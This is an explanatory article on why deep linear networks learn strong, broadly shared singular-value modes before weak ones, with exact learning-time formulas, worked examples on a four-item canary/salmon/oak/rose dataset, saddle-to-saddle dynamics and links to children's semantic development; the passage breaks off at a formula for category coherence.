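# Why deep linear networks learn broadly shared structure first, and how far the result carries

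## What is a deep linear network, and what does "broadly shared structure" mean?

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network that takes a list of numbers as input and multiplies it by two or more matrices of adjustable numbers in turn to produce its output. Most neural networks also apply a nonlinearity between one matrix and the next, such as setting every negative number to zero, which lets them represent complicated functions. Deep linear networks leave this step out. Theorists study them because they can derive an exact formula for how the network changes throughout training. The formula shows that the network tends to learn patterns shared by many training examples before it learns patterns found in only a few.

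In the best-known treatment, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli set out to explain why children generally grasp broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, before finer ones, such as bird against fish. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had produced the same order, but they used toy data that made it hard to tell which aspect of the data was responsible. Using a linear network makes it possible to identify that aspect.

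### Weights, error and gradient descent

The network in that work receives an item x, such as a canary, and must output the item's properties y. A first matrix W₁ turns x into activities h = W₁x in a middle or "hidden" layer, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into the prediction ŷ = W₂W₁x. The entries of the two matrices are the weights, which training adjusts.

Squared error measures how wrong a prediction is: take the gap between the desired and the predicted value of each property, square it, and add up the squares. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this error fastest. For the two-matrix network the steps after one item are

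ΔW₁ = λ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ and ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ,

where λ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

Each training step depends on a single item, whereas a distinction like "animals as opposed to plants" is a fact about the whole collection. The network can learn such a distinction because, with a small learning rate, it goes through all the items before its weights have changed much, so the average over the data drives the change. Saxe and colleagues worked out that average and found that it depends on the data only through two matrices. The input correlation matrix, the average of xxᵀ, records which inputs occur together. The input-output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ, records which outputs go with which inputs. Two datasets for which both matrices are the same will train a linear network in the same way, however else they differ.

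### What depth changes

The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so a shallow network with the single matrix W = W₂W₁ can compute everything the deep one can. Depth adds no expressive power and can reduce it. If the hidden layer has fewer units than the data have independent patterns, the network learns only the strongest patterns, one per hidden unit, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in its review of the theory.

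Depth does change the course of learning. In the update rules above, the step for W₁ contains W₂ as a factor, and the step for W₂ contains h, which depends on W₁. The smallest case has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, so the matrices shrink to two numbers, a and b, and the prediction for an input of 1 is ab. If the target is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, the error is almost 1 at first, but a changes at a rate of b times the error, or about 0.01, and b changes at the same rate. Their product starts at 0.0001 and grows at a rate of only about 0.0002. A shallow network with one weight of 0.0001 would start at a rate of about 1, roughly 5,000 times as fast. The deep network speeds up later because each increase in a enlarges the steps of b, and vice versa. This feedback lets the network learn strong patterns ahead of weak ones, as the next section shows.

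### Four items and seven properties

A small dataset of four living things recurs throughout this literature, and Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) call it the canonical example in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property that the others lack.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
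|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs are one-hot, meaning each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when that item appears and 0 otherwise. No two items have similar inputs, so any similarity between them inside the network must come from their properties. One-hot coding is convenient but not essential. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli point out in their *Supplementary Information* that any set of input patterns at right angles to one another would lead to the same course of learning.

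With one-hot inputs, multiplying y by xᵀ writes an item's properties into that item's column and leaves the other columns empty. Summed over the four items, the input-output correlation matrix is simply the table above. (Averaging would divide every entry by four. A common factor of this kind scales all the patterns alike and leaves their ratios as they were.)

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits such a matrix into a sum of independent patterns:

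s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ.

Each v is a list of weights on the items, and each u is a list of weights on the properties. Each list, as a vector, has length one. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The number s in front, the singular value, measures the strength of the pattern. Jarvis and colleagues call each s, together with its u and v, a mode. A mode links a set of items that vary together to a set of properties that vary together.

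We can find the modes for the four items by hand, using a table of how many properties each pair shares. Every item has three properties, so it shares three with itself. The two animals share two (grow and move), the two plants share two (grow and roots), and an animal and a plant share one. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of this table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a list of item weights whose pattern it leaves unchanged. If every item has a weight of 1, each row of the table gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the factor is 7. If the animals have +1 and the plants −1, the factor is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. If canary has +1, salmon −1 and the plants zero, the factor is 3 − 2 = 1, and the same contrast between oak and rose also gives 1. The singular values are therefore √7 (about 2.65), √3 (about 1.73), 1 and 1.

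| Singular value | Weights on the items | Effect on the properties | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| √7 | the same for all four | raises all seven, grow the most | all living things |
| √3 | animals positive, plants negative | raises move, fly and swim for animals, and roots, bark and petals for plants | animal against plant |
| 1 | canary positive, salmon negative | tells fly from swim | canary against salmon |
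| 1 | oak positive, rose negative | tells bark from petals | oak against rose |

Adding the modes one at a time rebuilds the data. The all-living-things mode alone assigns every item the same values: 1 for grow, ½ for move, ½ for roots, and ¼ for each of the four unique properties. These values are the average of the four columns. For the canary, adding the animal-plant mode raises move to 1 and lowers roots to 0. It also raises both fly and swim to ½, because this mode does not distinguish a canary from a salmon. Adding the canary-salmon mode then raises fly to 1 and lowers swim to 0. The squared singular values sum to 12, the number of ones in the table, and the all-living-things mode accounts for 7 of the 12.

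A property can depend on several modes. "Grow" depends on only one, but "fly" depends on three, so a linear network gets "canaries fly" right only once it has learned all three. The split into modes also isn't always unique. The last two singular values here are equal, so blends of the canary-salmon and oak-rose contrasts would serve as well as the two pure contrasts. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes something similar for singular values that are close but not equal. The modes with those values stay separate from all the others as a group, but within the group the network's layers need not align mode by mode.

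### What "shared" can mean

In the review chapter *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) summarize the theory by saying that a deep linear network learns the SVD of the input-output correlations mode by mode, each on a time scale inversely related to its singular value. Their summary includes nothing about breadth. "Broadly shared" is an interpretation of what a large singular value means in data like the four living things, and people use the phrase for at least three things that raise singular values in different ways.

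The strength of a shared pattern depends on how many items share it and how many properties they have in common. Saxe and colleagues hid a category in a large noisy table and found that its singular value grows with the square root of the product of these two numbers. Without noise or overlap with other categories, a single property that belongs to 100 items has a singular value of √100 = 10, while ten items that have 40 properties in common have a singular value of √400 = 20. The narrower category is twice as strong because its items share many more properties.

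A pattern can also be frequent, meaning that it appears often in training. Suppose the canary appears three times as often as each other item. Each property still belongs to the same number of items, but the canary's column is now three times as large. The top singular value rises from 2.65 to about 5.4, and about 92 percent of that mode's squared item weights now fall on the canary, so a mode that represented living things in general now mostly represents the canary. The exact solution no longer strictly applies here, because unequal exposure also changes the input correlations, and the derivation needs those to line up with the modes. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) gives a cleaner result on frequency for linear networks that learn to generate data from several clusters of unequal size. In these networks, the time to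 learn a cluster is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so a cluster with 5 percent of the examples takes roughly four times as long as one with 20 percent.

Finally, a pattern can be shared in the sense that it gives the same output for every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied the best answer a learner can give if it ignores its input. Under squared error this is the average output, and for the four living things it coincides with the all-living-things mode. They proved that the constant mode has the largest singular value whenever all similarities among inputs and among outputs are positive and the uniform pattern is an eigenvector of both similarity tables, with an eigenvalue that no other pattern shares. Bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to a layer's activity,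 strengthen this mode further, even if they start at zero. Early in training, linear networks with bias terms gave nearly the same output for every input, because they had learned how common each property is but not which living things have it.

This kind of sharing depends heavily on how the data are encoded. Subtracting from each property its average over the four items leaves the differences between items unchanged, but it removes the √7 mode and makes animal against plant the strongest pattern. The animal-against-plant mode involves all four items, as the all-living-things mode does, but with opposite signs. It pushes the output toward "move" for two items and away from it for the other two. Because a mode can span the whole dataset without pushing the output the same way for every item, "shared mode" here means a mode on which many items or tasks have weight of the same sign, so that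 it pushes the output the same way in all of them.

Saxe and colleagues show that when inputs are correlated, learning time depends on the singular value multiplied by how much the relevant input varies, so the singular value alone does not determine the order of learning. In their example, a network must report how much wider than tall a rectangle is. The more closely width and height are correlated across the training rectangles, the less their difference varies, and the longer the network takes to learn it. According to the survey of gradient flow, it remains unclear whether networks still learn modes in sequence when all the modes influence one another during training.

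The result matters beyond psychology because developers shape AI systems largely through the data and rewards they train them on. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment (the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want), cites the linear-network result as a case in which stronger patterns enter a model "earlier and more robustly" than weaker ones. Some people argue more specifically that if a behavior is useful in many training tasks, training will reinforce it first, and it will become a lasting general drive that the system carries into situations where nobody asked for it. For that to happen, the behavior would have to form a strong shared mode across tasks, and strong modes would have to keep their advantage in nonlinear networks that learn from reward.

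## Why are strong modes learned before weak ones?

A deep linear network learns strong modes first because each mode grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate set by its singular value. When all modes start close to zero, a modest difference in rate causes a long delay in learning the weak ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* by reducing the training of the whole network to one short equation per mode.

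### From two matrices to one equation per mode

Over a pass through the data, the update rules for single items add up to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁C) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ.

Here Σ is the input-output correlation matrix, C is the input correlation matrix, and t counts passes through the data. The time constant τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives τ = 100 passes. For the four living things, if we sum over the items instead of averaging, Σ is the table of properties and C is the identity matrix. The bracket then simplifies to Σ − W₂W₁, the difference between the table and the network's current predictions.

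In this form, a change in one weight can affect all the others. The SVD separates them. Write Σ = USVᵀ, where the columns of U are the property patterns, the columns of V are the item patterns, and S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then describe the weights in terms of the same patterns: W₁ = RM₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UM₂Rᵀ, where R is any rotation of the hidden layer. M₁ records how strongly each item pattern drives each hidden direction, and M₂ records how strongly each hidden direction drives each property pattern. After substitution the rotations cancel, leaving

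τ dM₁/dt = M₂ᵀ(S − M₂M₁) and τ dM₂/dt = (S − M₂M₁)M₁ᵀ.

The data now enter only through the singular values in S, but the modes can still interact because they share the hidden layer. Each mode has one list of weights leading into the hidden units and another leading out. Saxe and colleagues found that the two lists of the same mode lengthen each other and turn each other toward the same hidden direction, while the incoming list of one mode and the outgoing list of another push each other apart until they are at right angles. This competition between modes makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start.

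If each mode begins with a hidden direction of its own, there is no competition, and the equations keep it that way. Two numbers then describe a mode completely: its strength c in the first matrix and its strength d in the second. They obey

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

which is the network with one hidden unit from the previous section, with s as its target. Let a = cd be the learned strength of the mode, meaning how much of it the whole network has acquired. The product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). The difference c² − d² never changes during training, so if c and d start out equal they stay equal, and c² and d² both equal a. The result is

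da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

Small random weights come close to meeting both conditions. Two vectors of many small random numbers have nearly the same length, and the overlaps between different modes start small and decay. Saxe and colleagues checked this by training a linear network from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The modes rose along curves close to the predicted ones, with some delay caused by competition that the formula leaves out.

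### The learning curve

The equation has two factors that depend on a. While a is small, s − a is almost s, and the mode grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ. The feedback between the two layers drives this growth, and s sets its rate because the error along the mode, which at the start is almost s, multiplies both layers' gradients. Later, s − a shrinks toward zero and growth stops. The full solution from a starting value a₀ is an S-shaped curve:

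a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Solving for time instead, the mode moves from a₀ to a in

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))].

If the mode starts at a small value ε and training counts as finished when a comes within ε of s, this simplifies to

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The time is inversely proportional to the singular value, apart from a logarithm that changes slowly.

Suppose every mode for the four living things starts at ε = 0.001. After one τ, the all-living-things mode has grown about 185-fold, the animal-plant mode about 31-fold, and the canary-salmon and oak-rose modes about 7-fold each. The all-living-things mode reaches half its final strength at about 1.5τ, the animal-plant mode at 2.2τ, and the other two at 3.5τ. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times are about 150, 220 and 350 passes through the four items.

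In the exact solution, each mode follows its own equation, which does not include the other modes' singular values. All four modes grow from the first step, so a weak mode can start growing before the strong ones finish. If the animal-plant distinction vanished from the data while the canary-salmon mode kept its singular value, the network would not learn to tell a canary from a salmon any sooner.

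The stages separate more clearly when the starting weights are smaller. At ε = 0.001 they overlap, and the animal-plant mode has already reached 23 percent when the all-living-things mode is about 84 percent complete, at 1.8τ. Lowering ε to one millionth delays the half-learning times of the strongest and weakest modes to about 2.8τ and 6.9τ, so the gap between them grows from about 2τ to about 4τ. The main rise of each mode takes as long as before, about 0.8τ from 10 to 90 percent for the strongest mode. As ε shrinks toward zero, the share of training taken up by these transitions therefore approaches zero, and plateaus fill the remaining time.

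### Why one matrix is not enough

Strong modes also account for more of the error, which could seem reason enough for the network to learn them first. A network with one matrix shows that it is not. Saxe and colleagues worked out the same average for such a network, where the learned strength b of a mode obeys

db/dt = (s − b)/τ, with solution b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ).

A strong mode still gets larger steps, in proportion to its singular value s, but it has proportionally further to rise. Starting from near zero, every mode completes half of its rise in about 0.7τ and 90 percent in about 2.3τ, whatever the value of s.

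| Mode | s | Half learned, two matrices | Within ε of s, two matrices | Half learned, one matrix | Within ε of s, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all living things | 2.65 | 1.5τ | 3.0τ | 0.7τ | 7.9τ |
| animal against plant | 1.73 | 2.2τ | 4.3τ | 0.7τ | 7.5τ |
| canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ | 0.7τ | 6.9τ |

By the stricter measure, which requires a mode to come within 0.001 of its target, the strongest mode of the one-matrix network finishes last because a larger target takes slightly longer to reach. For a mode with s = 1, both networks finish at 6.9τ, but the one-matrix network reaches half its target in a tenth of that time, while the two-matrix network takes half of it.

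A one-matrix network trained on the same table learns the "all living things" and "canary against salmon" modes at the same relative pace, so the ordering by strength depends on multiplying weights across layers.

### Three or more matrices

With D matrices, and with a mode's strength starting out equal in all of them, Saxe and colleagues obtained

τ da/dt = D a^(2 − 2/D) (s − a).

For D = 2 this is the earlier equation. For larger D the power of a exceeds 1, so a very small mode grows more slowly relative to its own size than a somewhat larger one. Growth begins more sluggishly than an exponential and then accelerates sharply. Ignoring the final approach to s and integrating the rest gives an approximate escape time, the time a mode needs to get away from near zero:

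t ≈ τ ε^(−(D−2)/D) / ((D − 2)s).

For three matrices and ε = 0.001, the factor ε^(−1/3) equals 10, so the escape time is 10τ/s. In the example of the four living things, the escape time is about 3.8τ for the all-living-things mode, 5.8τ for animal against plant, and 10τ for the two finer contrasts.

A three-matrix network learns modes in the same order as a two-matrix network, but the starting size ε matters much more. Reducing ε from one thousandth to one millionth roughly doubles the learning times with two matrices and multiplies them by ten with three. At the smaller ε, the weakest modes in the three-matrix network escape at about 100τ, some 62τ after the strongest one. A training run of fixed length could easily end in that interval, with the strong mode learned and the weak ones still near zero.

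These times assume that the learning rate and the starting strength of the whole product are fixed. In practice both change with depth, so a deeper network is not always slower by this much. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers, counting the input and output layers, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tuned the learning rate separately for each depth and started every mode at 0.001. Learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. They later concluded, in work on semantic development, that adding the first hidden layer makes the main qualitative difference, and that further layers change the speed of learning but not its stages.

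### How frequency enters

So far every item has appeared equally often. The effect of unequal frequency follows from an appendix in which Saxe and colleagues allow the inputs to vary by different amounts along different modes. If q is the average squared size of the input along a mode, the equation for two matrices becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − qa).

The early growth rate is still 2s/τ, but the mode now settles at s/q instead of s.

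Suppose that each input unit stands for a task, that each task has outputs of its own, and that training draws tasks at random. Time now counts single examples, not passes. A task that appears with probability p contributes to the average only on those occasions, so its entries in the input-output correlation matrix shrink by a factor of p. Its input is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so q equals p as well. If s is the strength the mode would have if the task appeared every time, the equation is

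τ da/dt = 2a(ps − pa) = 2pa(s − a).

The value of a still settles at s, but learning takes 1/p times as long. With s = 1 and ε = 0.001, a task that makes up 40 percent of the examples reaches half strength after about 8.6τ examples, while one that makes up 10 percent needs about 34.5τ.

The early growth rate depends on a task's frequency p and singular value s only through their product ps, so a task with twice the singular value and half the frequency of another takes about as long to learn. The factor p multiplies the growth rate for any number of matrices. With one matrix, the equation is τ db/dt = p(s − b), so the network learns frequent tasks before rare ones even though it does not learn strong modes before weak ones. If a trained system learns common behavior first, the order alone therefore does not show that depth is responsible.

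The factor of 1/p is exact only when the tasks' outputs are separate, or at least orthogonal. When tasks overlap, unequal frequency also changes which patterns are modes, as it did when the canary appeared three times as often as the other living things.

### From saddle to saddle

The same process can be described geometrically using the loss, which is the total error as a function of all the weights. When every weight is zero, the network outputs zero, and each layer's gradient is zero because the other layer is zero. The error is still large, and this point is a saddle, where some directions lead downhill even though the gradient is zero. Training that starts with small weights starts close to this saddle.

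From there, the strongest mode grows fastest and moves the network away. When that mode has almost reached its final strength, its gradient is small again, and the other modes are still near zero if the initial weights were small enough. The network is now near a second saddle, and it moves toward a third as the next mode grows. For the four living things, the squared error summed over the table starts at 12, 1 for each property of each item. Learning a mode reduces this error by s², so training passes near saddles with errors of 5 and 2 before the error reaches zero. The last drop covers two modes at once because their singular values are equal.

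The network's map has a higher rank, meaning more independent modes, at each successive saddle during training. Many other saddles exist. For example, a network that had learned to distinguish canaries from salmon perfectly, with every other mode at exactly zero, would also have no gradient. Training from small weights avoids those saddles because the strong modes have already outgrown the weak ones.

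The exact solution covers this passage only when every mode starts with its own hidden direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies ordinary random starting weights, drawn from a bell curve and multiplied by a factor α, and analyzes the path of training in the limit as α goes to zero. It proves that the first stage follows the same path as a network with one unit in each hidden layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers. This path leads from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank one, along the strongest pattern in the gradient at the origin, which under squared error is the strongest mode. The proof requires that no other pattern ties for the largest singular value, but the starting weights don't have to be balanced or aligned. The result holds with probability 1 for networks of two or three matrices and with probability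 at least one half for deeper ones.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that, after the first stage, training continues through saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a solution. In one experiment, they trained a network of four matrices to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 table of rank three, and the error passed through three plateaus. The conjecture remains unproved for two reasons. First, the proof of the first stage relies on random initial weights to rule out unlucky directions of departure, but training has already shaped the weights by the time the network reaches the second saddle. The network may arrive along a direction from which the expected escape does not follow. Adding a little random noise near each saddle could fix this. Second, in networks of more than two matrices, the loss around the rank-one saddle has a different shape from the loss around zero, so the same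 analysis does not apply.

Whatever order it learns the modes in, a deep linear network cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum, because its loss has none. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* points out that with more than two matrices, some saddles are so flat that even the curvature of the loss gives no direction of descent. In practice, training near them can slow so much that someone watching the error might stop it too early.

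### Noise from small batches

The derivation uses the average gradient over all the data, but developers normally train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the resulting noise to the theory in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They assumed that the modes stay aligned, the layers stay balanced, and each batch contains fresh examples. Under these assumptions, each mode still has its own equation, which includes random fluctuations as well as the gradient.

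The size of those fluctuations depends on how much of the mode the network has learned. When the targets contain no random error, the noise along a mode is almost zero while a is near zero, rises as the network learns the mode, and disappears once a reaches s. The noise peaks at a = s/2 for two matrices and at a = 0.6s for four. A burst of noise along a mode therefore means that the network is in the middle of learning it. If the targets contain random errors, the mode keeps fluctuating around a value close to s after it is learned, and these fluctuations are wider for larger learning rates and smaller batches.

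In an experiment with six matrices and five modes, Corlouer and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent learned the modes in descending order of singular value, as full gradient descent did, but took longer. They also ran networks without enforcing balance or alignment, and the main predictions held qualitatively. These experiments are stronger evidence for the order than their equations are, because the equations assume alignment and so rule out in advance that noise could mix the modes. The equations are less reliable for timing. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equations needed about 30.

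### Assumptions, and what happens without them

The exact formulas assume small, aligned and balanced initial weights, nearly uncorrelated inputs, squared error and small gradient steps. Some of these assumptions are needed only for the formulas, but violating others can change the order in which modes are learned.

The order depends most on the initial weights being small. A weak mode can be learned before a strong one if it starts far enough ahead, and the formula for learning time gives the required head start. If the all-living-things mode starts at 0.001, the canary-salmon mode would have to start at about 0.048, nearly 50 times higher, to reach half strength at the same time. If the all-living-things mode starts at one millionth, the canary-salmon mode would have to start about 3,700 times higher. Very small random weights therefore preserve the order, since chance is unlikely to produce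 so large a difference. Earlier training can easily produce one, and Saxe and colleagues warn that their solution does not describe a network that starts with substantial knowledge. If the initial weights are large, the network can learn all the modes together instead of in stages.

How much faster strong modes are learned than weak ones also depends on the balance between the layers. Saxe and colleagues solved the case in which c and d start out unequal. If k is the difference between c² and d², which stays constant during learning, the time scale is τ/√(k² + s²). When k is small compared with s, this is close to the τ/s of the balanced case. When k is large, s hardly affects it. For k = 9, the rates for the strongest and weakest modes of the four living things differ by only about 4 percent. One layer is then so much stronger than the other that it barely changes relative to its size, and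 the network behaves like a one-matrix network with a faster learning rate.

Modes compete if their hidden directions overlap at the start of training. This competition causes a delay and then fades if the initial weights are small and random. If the initial weights are large and overlapping, each mode's progress depends on the others, so no single equation describes any one mode.

The solution still holds when inputs vary by different amounts along different modes, as the equation with q shows. The singular value s already includes that variation. The final strength of the mode is s/q, so the early growth rate depends on the final strength multiplied by q. This is why the network in the rectangle example learns slowly when width and height are closely correlated. The separate equations no longer hold when the directions in which the inputs vary do not match the modes, because learning one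 mode then changes the error along another. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues still applies to the first stage, because it requires no assumption about correlations among the inputs.

With squared error, the force driving each mode is s − a. Other measures of error give a different curve. Jacot and colleagues prove the first stage for a wide class of convex error measures, with the strongest pattern in the gradient at zero replacing the strongest mode. For some of these, including cross-entropy, the usual measure for classification, the weights can grow without limit. The mode then has no final strength to approach, so "half learned" is undefined.

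Saxe and colleagues assume small steps, which requires a learning rate far below 1/s₁, where s₁ is the largest singular value of the summed correlation matrix. For the four living things, 1/s₁ is about 0.38. Above that value, the all-living-things mode cannot settle at its target because each step overshoots by more than the last. All modes share one learning rate, so the strongest mode limits how fast the network can learn the weakest. Optimizers that rescale the steps for different weights relax this limit and can also change the order in which modes are learned.

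## Why do broad categories usually come before fine ones, and when do they not?

A deep linear network learns broad categories first if they have the largest singular values, which depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that they do when the data are structured like a family tree, in which properties pass from ancestors to descendants and occasionally change along the way. The proof helps explain why simulated networks, and perhaps children, separate animals from plants before birds from fish. In some other data, a finer distinction has a larger singular value than a broad one, so the network learns the finer one first.

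### Properties that pass down a tree

In this model the items are the tips of a tree, like living species at the ends of evolutionary branches. Each property, such as having fins, starts at the root with a value of +1 (present) or −1 (absent), chosen by a coin toss. Each node below copies its parent's value but flips the sign with a small probability f. The values at the tips show which items have the property. Repeating the process independently for each property fills in a table of items and properties.

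Two items with a recent common ancestor have had few chances to diverge, so they agree on most properties. Their similarity is the product of their values for each property, averaged over many properties. It is 1 if they agree on everything and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. If each property flips with probability f along each branch, and both items lie m branches below their last common ancestor, their similarity is (1 − 2f)^(2m). With f = 0.15, which Saxe and colleagues used in one simulation, the similarity is 0.49 for items with the same parent, 0.24 for those that share only a grandparent, and 0.12 for those that share only a great-grandparent.

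The eigenvalues for eight items in a tree with three levels of two-way splits are calculated the same way as for the four living things. Each eigenvalue is an item's total similarity to everything on its own side of a contrast, minus its total similarity to everything on the other side.

| Mode | How many | Calculation | Eigenvalue | Singular value, finest = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight items alike | 1 | 1 + 0.49 + 2(0.240) + 4(0.118) | 2.44 | 2.19 |
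| four against four | 1 | 1 + 0.49 + 2(0.240) − 4(0.118) | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| two against two | 2 | 1 + 0.49 − 2(0.240) | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| one against one | 4 | 1 − 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |

Apart from the uniform mode at the top, each mode contrasts the branches that meet at one node and gives items outside those branches a weight of zero. A contrast high in the tree has a larger eigenvalue because each item resembles several others on its own side, and these similarities add up. In a contrast between two single items, each side contains only one item. Saxe and colleagues proved that the eigenvalue falls with every step down a regularly branching tree. The proof assumes only that items with a more recent common ancestor are more similar, and that even the most distantly related items have positive similarity. Random sign flips can produce such data.

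Because learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value, the network learns the splits from the root down. The delay between levels can be long when each node has many branches. If every node has nine branches and every level adds the same amount of similarity, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the one above it.

### Progressive differentiation

Psychologists call this splitting of broad categories into finer ones progressive differentiation. In the linear network, it happens in the hidden layer as well as in the predictions. An item's position along a mode is its weight on that mode multiplied by the square root of the mode's learned strength, so two items move apart only as the network learns the modes that distinguish them. Before training, when all the modes of the four living things have the same tiny strength, the canary is as far from the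 salmon as it is from the oak. If that strength is 0.001, the squared distance from canary to oak is about five times that from canary to salmon by 2.6τ. The ratio falls to about 1.4 once the network has learned every mode.

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had found the same sequence in a nonlinear network, described in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*. They trained it on a handmade set of animals and plants, and its hidden layer separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues reprinted the book's two-dimensional plot of this hidden layer beside their own plot for a linear network, and the two look much alike. Because the datasets were different and the comparison is by eye, the resemblance is stronger evidence about the order of the splits than about their timing. The linear network's plot does establish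 that progressive differentiation can occur without nonlinearity.

Generalization also narrows during training. Suppose the network is taught that oaks have a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. It then predicts the property for another item j with strength h_j·h_oak / |h_oak|², where h is an item's hidden activity. For the four living things at 1.5τ, this strength is 0.95 for the rose and 0.77 for the canary, so the network extends a fact about oaks to nearly everything. At 2.6τ the values are 0.86 and 0.28, so it extends the fact mainly to plants. At the end of training they are 0.37 and 0.14.

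Saxe and colleagues cite several findings on children that fit these results. Children learn broad distinctions first, and their knowledge can change little for long periods and then reorganize abruptly. Younger children also extend a new fact, such as that canaries are warm-blooded, to more distantly related things than older children do. The match is qualitative, and other accounts address some of the same findings, including the view that children build and revise intuitive theories.

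### Why the network briefly predicts that salmon fly

Children also hold false beliefs they could not have learned from direct experience. An example from the psychologist Susan Carey is the belief that worms have bones. The linear network makes similar errors because it learns a broad pattern before the narrower one that corrects it.

For "salmon can fly", the correct output is 0, which the network reaches by adding three contributions. The all-living-things mode contributes +0.25, because one in four of these living things flies. The animal-plant mode adds another +0.25, because the one that flies is an animal. The canary-salmon mode contributes −0.5. Each contribution grows with its mode, so the two positive ones grow first. With a starting strength of 0.001, the predictions change as follows.

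| Time | "Salmon can fly" | "Canary can fly" | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1.5τ | 0.14 | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| 2.0τ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 2.6τ | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 3.5τ | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 5.0τ | 0.02 | 0.98 | less than 0.01 |

The error peaks at about 0.38 rather than 0.5 because the canary-salmon mode starts to grow before the animal-plant mode is complete. If the modes start at one millionth, the stages overlap less and the peak is about 0.48, at 5.1τ. The error for every other zero in the table of properties rises and falls in a similar way. For example, the error for "Canary has roots" peaks at about 0.31 near 1.8τ, when the network has learned how common roots are but little about which items have them.

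Gradient descent lowers the total error throughout, even when some predictions get worse, because others improve by more. When the network adds the animal-plant mode to the all-living-things mode, its predictions for "move" and "roots" become correct, which removes 2 from the squared error. It also stops predicting flying and swimming for plants, and bark and petals for animals, which removes another 0.5. Its predictions for the four correct pairings, such as "canary can fly", rise from ¼ to ½, which removes 1.25. Four wrong predictions also rise from ¼ to ½: that salmon fly, canaries swim, oaks have petals and roses have bark. These add 0.75, so the total error falls by 3. The wrong predictions rise because the network still gives the canary and the salmon identical outputs at this stage, and ½ is the best single answer to "can it fly?" for the pair.

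The false prediction lasts until the network learns the correcting mode. If the two modes have singular values s and s − Δ, with Δ small, Saxe and colleagues estimate the delay at about τΔ ln(s/ε)/s², where ε is the starting strength. The delay is longer when Δ is larger or ε is smaller.

A network with one matrix does not make this error on the same data. All its modes complete the same fraction of their rise at any moment, so the contributions of +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5 cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues proved that each prediction of such a network moves steadily toward its final value, but the proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In the more general equations that Rubruck and colleagues used to study constant answers, the speed of a mode in a one-matrix network depends on how strongly the inputs vary along it. Adding a bias term, which acts as an extra input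 shared by all the items, makes the all-living-things mode in the four-item example five times as fast as the others. The prediction that salmon fly then rises to about 0.13 before it returns to zero, so a temporary false generalization does not prove that a network is deep.

### Categories that are too faint to learn

In the tree model every split has its own mode. In noisy data a small category may have none. Saxe and colleagues analyzed a table of N_o objects and N_f features containing a hidden category of K_o objects and K_f features. A feature of the category occurs in each of its objects with probability p, and everywhere else in the table features occur with a lower probability q. Whether a linear network can find the category depends on a quantity they call category coherence:

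C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

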